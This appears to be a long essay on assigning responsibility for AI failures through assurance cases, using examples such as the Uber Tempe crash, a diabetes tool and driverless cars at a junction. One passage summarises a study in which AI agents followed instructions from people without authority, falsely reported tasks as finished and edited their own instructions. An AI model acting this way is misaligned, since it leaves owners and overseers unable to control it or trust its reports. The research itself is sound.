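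Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DCFA* that existing methods often pick out minor slips that later checks can correct, and so miss the decisive error. Whether a slip is minor depends on how well those checks work, which the team's designer partly controls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often after researchers changed its labelled source but kept the wording identical. If the garage's checker approved the price because of how the software labelled the message, part of the explanation lies with whoever built the team.

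### Owners, users and providers

The log also does not record who put last year's price list in the researcher's folder. That person may have done more than any of the agents to cause the wrong quote and, unlike the agents, could be asked to pay for the error.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) classifies people and firms by their authority over an agent. The owner sets the agent up, can change or revoke its permissions, and shapes its behaviour through instructions and access to tools. The provider supplies the underlying language model and shapes the agent's behaviour through training. Everyone else who deals with the agent is a non-owner. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, lasting memory and wide access to their own computers. Some agents carried out instructions from people who had no authority to give them.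 The study leaves open who should answer for the resulting harms. The question is hard because the owner granted the access, a non-owner gave the instruction, and the provider's model failed to distinguish the non-owner from the owner.

A record of who gave each instruction would help identify the responsible agent, but the names in it are weak evidence. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority, since it shows only what a participant called itself. In several cases, agents also reported finishing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. An investigator should therefore check an agent's account against records that the agent does not write, such as the database's history or the mail server's list of sent messages. The agents in this study could also edit their own instructions, so their current instructions may differ from those in force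 when something went wrong.

Al-Refai and colleagues list measures that would help, including logs that reveal tampering, saved versions of the agents' rules, a record of every change to their memory, and clear boundaries of responsibility over the system's life. With these, the garage could show which price list the researcher had on the day, who had put it there, what the checker's instructions were, and whether the provider had changed the model since the last correct quote. The records would not settle how the garage, its software supplier and the model's provider should share the lost €2,000, because that depends on what each had agreed to do, and most of those commitments are in contracts that the agents never see.

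## What these accounts can add to an assurance case

The garage needed its contracts and records only after it had sent the wrong quote, but the developer of a system that can injure people usually has to explain in an assurance case, before anything goes wrong, why the risk is acceptable. Part of the explanation is who can stop the system, who has to maintain it and who will notice when it fails.

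### Claims, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the red car stops for pedestrians in daylight". Evidence is a test result, a proof or another item that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. If the evidence is 10,000 successful stops on a test track, the argument has to show that the track is enough like a city street.

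Developers sometimes leave the argument out of an assurance case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template that puts evidence beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning to connect the two.

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. They put the main claim at the top and, below it, a strategy for dividing it into smaller claims. They keep dividing until evidence can support each claim. Boxes at the side state the context, such as what "acceptably safe" means. The finished case gives good reasons to believe the main claim, but new facts can still defeat them. For this reason, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of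 Defense, makes assurance depend on continued checks after deployment.

Safety projects usually record responsibility in a RACI matrix, a table that shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues consider this inadequate for the long supply chains of machine learning and for establishing legal liability. A RACI matrix can show who should write the hazard analysis for an autonomous car, but not whether anyone could stop the car.

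Ethics assurance arguments have a similar gap. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023), in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, extend the method from safety to ethics. The main claim in their argument pattern is that using a system will be ethically acceptable, meaning the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The claims beneath it concern benefits, unjustified harm, human autonomy and the fair distribution of all three, and transparency supports the whole argument.

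Porter and colleagues use the example of a driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The operator would have to list who benefits and who bears the remaining risks, then show that the balance is fair to each group. They leave responsibility out of this argument because it is complex and needs its own methods, but they envisage a separate responsibility argument that could connect to this one.

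To fill this gap, another University of York project aimed to identify which agents are responsible for which outcomes and to establish that this allocation is "well-justified and complete", according to the university's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project*.

### "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, analyse the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" one part at a time. The actor can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, and an asterisk marks the decisions, actions and omissions of machines. "Is responsible for" has four senses. They take three of them (causal, role and liability responsibility) from Hart, and suggest the NESS test for causation.

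Porter and colleagues' remaining sense of responsibility, moral responsibility, has two levels. An occurrence is "attributable" to an actor that caused it voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If the actor also fell short of a moral duty or standard, others may justly blame it. They call this second level "accountability", using the word much more broadly than for failure at an assigned task.

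Causing an outcome is necessary for attributability and, in this framework, for liability, but never sufficient for either. Investigators can therefore name a cause without accusing anybody. By contrast, guidance from NHS England advises people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because of its association with blame.

In this framework, an AI system can have tasks and be a cause, but it cannot have duties, be liable or be morally responsible. Porter and colleagues argue that such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. The formal accounts instead count, by convention, anything that selects among actions as an agent. A result such as "blue could have braked" can still go into a York model, but only as a fact about blue's design. The moral and legal questions then concern the people and firms that chose the design.

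Porter and colleagues also give four criteria for assigning a role fairly: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the actor's abilities and support, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. Taking over a self-driving car instantly, for example, is not achievable for a person. A demand that an engineer deliver on time when the product is not yet safe conflicts with the engineer's other duties. Formal models can help assess these last two criteria by showing whether an agent can do one task and whether it can do several together. Whether a role is clear and suits its context remains a matter of judgement.

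A fictional accident at sea shows how the framework treats someone who has lost control. A remote operator sees that a crewless cargo ship is about to hit a crewed vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can change its course. The ship switches to its own collision-avoidance system, which fails to identify the other vessel because salt has built up on the cameras. Several sailors die. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to steer, because no command would have reached the ship. Porter and colleagues then ask whether the operator could have warned the other crew, and add that action to their diagram. A model of strategic power would raise the same question only if the modeller had listed the warning among the operator's actions.

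### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was or that she was moving into its path. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software lost the record of her path each time it reclassified her, so it could not predict where she was going.

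The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was reading work messages. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on her to intervene. It had also stopped putting a second employee in the car.

In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) first analysed the crash with a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in rail and aviation. The event to avoid, here a pedestrian in the car's path, is in the middle. The barriers that should prevent it, such as detecting her, predicting her path and alerting the driver, are on the left, and those that should limit the harm, such as emergency braking, are on the right. The driver appears on both sides. The diagram shows that most of the barriers were Uber's job,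 but it omits the regulators and the pressure from company directors. Bow-ties usually leave out barriers that nobody built, and regulatory oversight was one.

The group then went through the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, and matched each finding to a role. Of the 17 findings they list, 11 describe something that contributed to the accident. Six of these concern Uber, three concern regulators and lawmakers, one concerns the driver's inattention, and one Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

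The legal consequences were distributed very differently. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that such a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car.

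Ryan and colleagues call a human operator a "liability sink" when the operator takes the blame for what an AI system did, even though they didn't create its outputs and may not have understood them well enough. Porter and colleagues add that the operator is often the easiest person to sue. The related term "moral crumple zone" compares the operator to the part of a car that takes the force of an impact.

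Vasquez fits this description only in part. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause, and Porter and colleagues agree that she was negligent. Six findings about Uber and one about her do not show that Uber was six times as responsible, because a count doesn't measure the importance of each finding. The stronger complaint is that no court examined Uber's part.

Ryan and colleagues' own diagram of the crash labels each task with what went wrong, for example "(Late) Warning of collision". In it, Uber is morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its insufficient risk analysis, because staff were under heavy pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. This is too generous to Uber. Pressure from managers may excuse an individual engineer, but it hardly excuses the company whose managers applied it. The diagram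 cannot represent this difference because it shows Uber as a single actor.

A formal check before the tests began could have shown that Vasquez was a single point of failure for an emergency stop, with a degree of responsibility of 1, because emergency braking was switched off and there was no second employee in the car. If Uber had left the braking on, and it had worked in that situation, the car would have had a second form of protection.

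### Reviewing roles before an accident

The method in *What's my role?* has two stages. A team of specialists first lists the actors, their tasks and the resources they produce, such as data or warnings, and draws the links between them. The team then goes through each task with a set of guidewords. Guidewords come from hazard and operability studies, in which engineers ask what would happen if, say, a process received too much of a chemical. Ryan and colleagues adapted theirs from earlier work on human tasks. The last column of the table adds the formal check that comes closest to each:

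| Guideword | What the team looks for | Closest formal check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A task that nobody does | Look for hazards that no agent with a relevant task can prevent |
| Misassigned | A task given to an unsuitable actor | Test whether the actor can do it with the information it has |
| Overloaded | An actor with too many tasks or too heavy a burden | Test whether the actor can do all its tasks together |
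| Duplicated or conflicting | Two actors who do the same job or obstruct each other | Check that their strategies work in combination |
| Early, late or out of order | A task done at the wrong time | Add a deadline and check again |
| Insufficient or incorrect | A task done badly | None, because this needs tests and inspection |

A guideword analysis needs only a diagram and some experts. It can raise problems that nobody has modelled, but it can't show that a problem is absent. A formal check can show that, but only for the situations in the model.

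Ryan and colleagues try the method on a medical tool they were developing. It predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a particular complication, such as a heart attack, within the next six months. A clinician uses the prediction as a second opinion and may ignore it. The tool also shows how strongly each item of patient data influenced the prediction. For instance, body mass index might have the most influence on a prediction of high blood pressure.

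The diagram includes actors well outside the consulting room. Many unknown staff at different clinics had filled the training database over the years, and several suppliers had written the software tools. No actor had the task of establishing good practice for developing this kind of AI system, because the guidance for medical devices was still in draft.

The published extract of the review lists seven problems. The remedies for two of them fall to the developer, who should assess the quality of the software tools and of the training data. The remedies for the other five fall mainly on the clinician, who should talk to the patient, study the tool's explanation, follow the patient's progress and put clinical expertise first. Ryan and colleagues point out that this could overload the clinician and lengthen consultations. The tool would then increase the clinician's burden of risk and could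 create another liability sink.

Some of the remedies are also weaker than they look. Four of the seven use the tool's explanation, which makes it one of the main safeguards. But according to another entry in the same extract from the review, the explanation may add little insight, because similar data can have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low.

Porter and colleagues mention one way to protect clinicians, taken from a study's advice to health services. Until product liability law changes, the services would use only AI tools that present information without making direct recommendations. This would reduce the pressure on clinicians to follow a bad recommendation, but they would also lose the second opinion.

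There is little evidence so far that the role review works. The method uncovered some missing roles and tasks, and experts reviewed it. However, the people who applied it also invented it, and the Tempe example used an accident whose causes they already knew. Ryan and colleagues suggest returning to the diabetes model if an incident occurs, to see whether the review had found the relevant problem.

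### An illustration: two cars at a junction

The following argument is an illustration with invented figures, and no company has submitted it to a regulator. Red and blue are driverless cars that share a junction. Blue often turns right past a building that hides pedestrians such as Alice. Each car has planning software and a separate emergency braking unit, and a remote operator can move a car that gets stuck. The main claim is that for every hazard at the junction, somebody who is able to prevent it has the task of doing so, and that an investigator could later establish who failed. Four smaller claims support it:

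| Claim | Formal result that would be evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every hazard has someone able to prevent it, given what they know | Model checking finds a strategy that avoids the hazard, still gets the cars across and relies only on information the agents have | The model omits a hazard or overstates what a car can see or do |
| Each task has a capable bearer | An ability test covers all of a bearer's tasks at once | The bearer never accepted the task or has other work |
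| No single failure removes protection | The strategy still works when the software removes each component in turn | Two components share a part that the model omits |
| The logs suffice to attribute a failure | No two histories with the same log lead to different verdicts | Records are missing, inaccurate or altered, or the court uses another definition |

**Preventing the hazard.** Without the requirement to get across, the check would be worthless, because a car that never moves cannot hit anyone. Suppose that blue sees Alice when she is 6 metres away, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 6 metres per second every second. If it turns at 5 metres per second, it stops within

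0.3 × 5 + 5² / (2 × 6) ≈ 3.6 metres.

Blue can therefore turn slowly and brake if Alice appears, a strategy that works whether or not she is behind the building. On ice, where the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 14 metres to stop. If the model doesn't include ice, the software will still correctly prove that the strategy works in the model, but the claim that it works at the real junction will be false.

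**Capable bearers.** Suppose a remote operator has three minutes to free a stuck car and needs two minutes for each car. The operator would pass a test with one car. But two cars that stop facing each other will probably call for help at the same time, as could have happened in the standoffs in San Francisco and Austin. If both need moving, the second will be freed after four minutes, one minute too late, so the test must cover simultaneous calls. The assurance case also needs a contract or written procedure showing that the operator's employer has accepted the task, because no calculation can establish that.

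**Single failures.** Suppose the planning software fails to brake for Alice once in 1,000 encounters and the emergency unit once in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail once in 100,000 encounters, and neither is a single point of failure. But if both depend on the same radar, which fails once in 10,000 encounters, the car fails to brake about 11 times in 100,000, or 11 times as often. As with the shared network in the database example, a model exposes this problem only if it includes the radar. An engineer should look for shared parts, power supplies and software before trusting the result.

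**Sufficient logs.** A camera on the building can warn blue about Alice. Suppose that blue turns fast and hits her, and that its log contains its speed and braking but not the messages it received. The log then doesn't show whether blue ignored a warning or never received one. If blue is to blame only when it could have foreseen the collision, the verdict depends on this missing information. Software can find such a gap by running two copies of the model and searching for a pair of histories with identical logs but different verdicts. Recording incoming messages would close the gap in this example.

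Under the safe-move test, however, blue is to blame in both histories because it could have turned slowly, so the shorter log is enough. A manufacturer therefore cannot decide what to record until someone has chosen which definition of blame will apply.

Even if all four claims are true, the cars may not be safe enough. The claims establish that some agent can prevent each hazard, but not how often it will. For example, planning software that fails to brake for one pedestrian in ten still has the ability to brake. The assurance case therefore still needs the usual evidence from road tests and simulations alongside the argument about responsibility.

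### Does the model match the system?

Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases. The others include tests, expert judgement and operational data. Proofs are most useful when engineers have specified how a system should behave. A neural network acquires its behaviour in training, so nobody has a full specification to check, and a model of a driverless car usually has to treat the car's perception as a simple action or variable.

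Such a simplification can hide failures like the one in the Tempe crash. A yes-or-no variable for "the car has detected a pedestrian" might have switched to yes 5.6 seconds before the impact, leaving plenty of time to stop. The real software had detected something but kept losing track of its path. Each ability in a formal model therefore needs its own claim and evidence. For the junction, one such claim would be that blue recognises a pedestrian at 6 metres within 0.3 seconds, in all light and weather in which it may drive.

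### Developers and regulators

Ryan Conmy and colleagues offer a template for arguing about roles. Its main claim is that the developer has identified, where possible, all the roles associated with the causes of a risk and has reduced their contribution to an acceptable level. Three claims support it: that the roles are known, that the contribution of each role to each risk is known, and that somebody manages each contribution. A formal model can support the last two for the agents it contains, but it cannot show that the list of agents is complete. Most of the formal examples include only the cars, people or software present at the event.

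A modeller can start the game earlier, so that in a model of Tempe, Uber moves first and chooses whether to leave emergency braking on and whether to send one employee or two. This works for choices with a few definite options, but much less well for an engineer who selects training data or a regulator who might have written many different rules. York diagrams can include such actors easily because the diagrams don't calculate anything. It makes sense to use a diagram to find the actors, then build a formal model of the parts where their options are clear.

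Whoever writes a case may also leave people out because they seem to be someone else's concern. Ryan Conmy and colleagues point out that manufacturers are expected to analyse their own systems but do not usually write the regulations. In Arizona, a safety assessment was voluntary. A manufacturer that took the existing rules as given could have written a case that was complete by its own standards but missed one of the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death.

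### Scale and the choice of definition

Building an assurance case takes fewer calculations than dividing blame. In a system of 40 components, software tests for single failures by removing each component in turn, which takes 40 checks. Testing every pair takes another 780. Calculating exact Shapley shares can require a value for every possible group of components. Each check can still be hard when the agents have limited information, but engineers have weeks to run the checks during development.

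Human attention may be the tighter limit. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can document every decision that affects safety. Their diabetes diagram uses a single symbol for all the staff who ever entered data, which keeps it readable but prevents reviewers from asking whether a particular clinic's records were poor.

An assurance case can use conflicting definitions of responsibility if its author states which one each claim uses. Goal Structuring Notation already provides context boxes for this. Claims about the future need a definition that tests what an agent is able to do with limited information, while claims about logs need whatever definition an investigator will apply afterwards. A manufacturer might choose the definition that suits it, but a regulator could prevent this by fixing the definitions for a whole class of vehicles in advance.

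Formal responsibility results have so far only been proposed as evidence for assurance. The agenda papers by Yazdanpanah and colleagues contain no assurance case, and the York examples rely on diagrams and expert judgement. Yazdanpanah and colleagues advocate programming AI systems to be responsible, but Ryan and colleagues write in their newer paper on evidence that no practical methods for doing so are known. This is a fair comment on building responsible machines, but checking whether a remote operator can do two jobs at once is a much smaller task, which existing planning and model-checking tools could already attempt on small models.

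### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have also adopted safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues object that this work mostly justifies a decision to deploy. In their account, the developer tests a finished model, fails to find dangerous capabilities and concludes that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the start of the design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system from the first design decisions until it goes out of service.

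Their objection matters for responsibility because many decisions that determine who can prevent a harm come early. Uber had switched off emergency braking before the fatal drive. A case that describes only the finished car might state that the driver must monitor the road but omit who had made her the last protection, and why.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the developer already wanted to do. Arguments about responsibility are especially prone to this, since it is easy to write that an operator is responsible for monitoring. The best reason to add a formal check is that the author then has to state what the operator can see, what the operator can do and how long it takes, and a reviewer can dispute each of these claims.

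Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. This answers the criticism only if developers work that way, and in the same paper they argue that the existing safety cases for frontier AI were mostly not produced that way.

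Lee and colleagues see a different difficulty. Traditional methods assume a stable design with known ways of failing, but developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training it. A developer can't assign someone to prevent a specific harm that nobody has foreseen, but it can assign someone to look for new capabilities and give them the power to delay a release.

Lee and colleagues add that a provider may update a model without the knowledge of the firm that built a product on it. Suppose the garage has promised to retest its quoting software after every such update. It has the task and the ability to run the tests, but if the provider does not announce its updates, the garage cannot tell when a test is due and so cannot reliably keep its promise. Either the provider has to give notice before each update, or the garage has to test the software every morning before it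 sends out any quotes.
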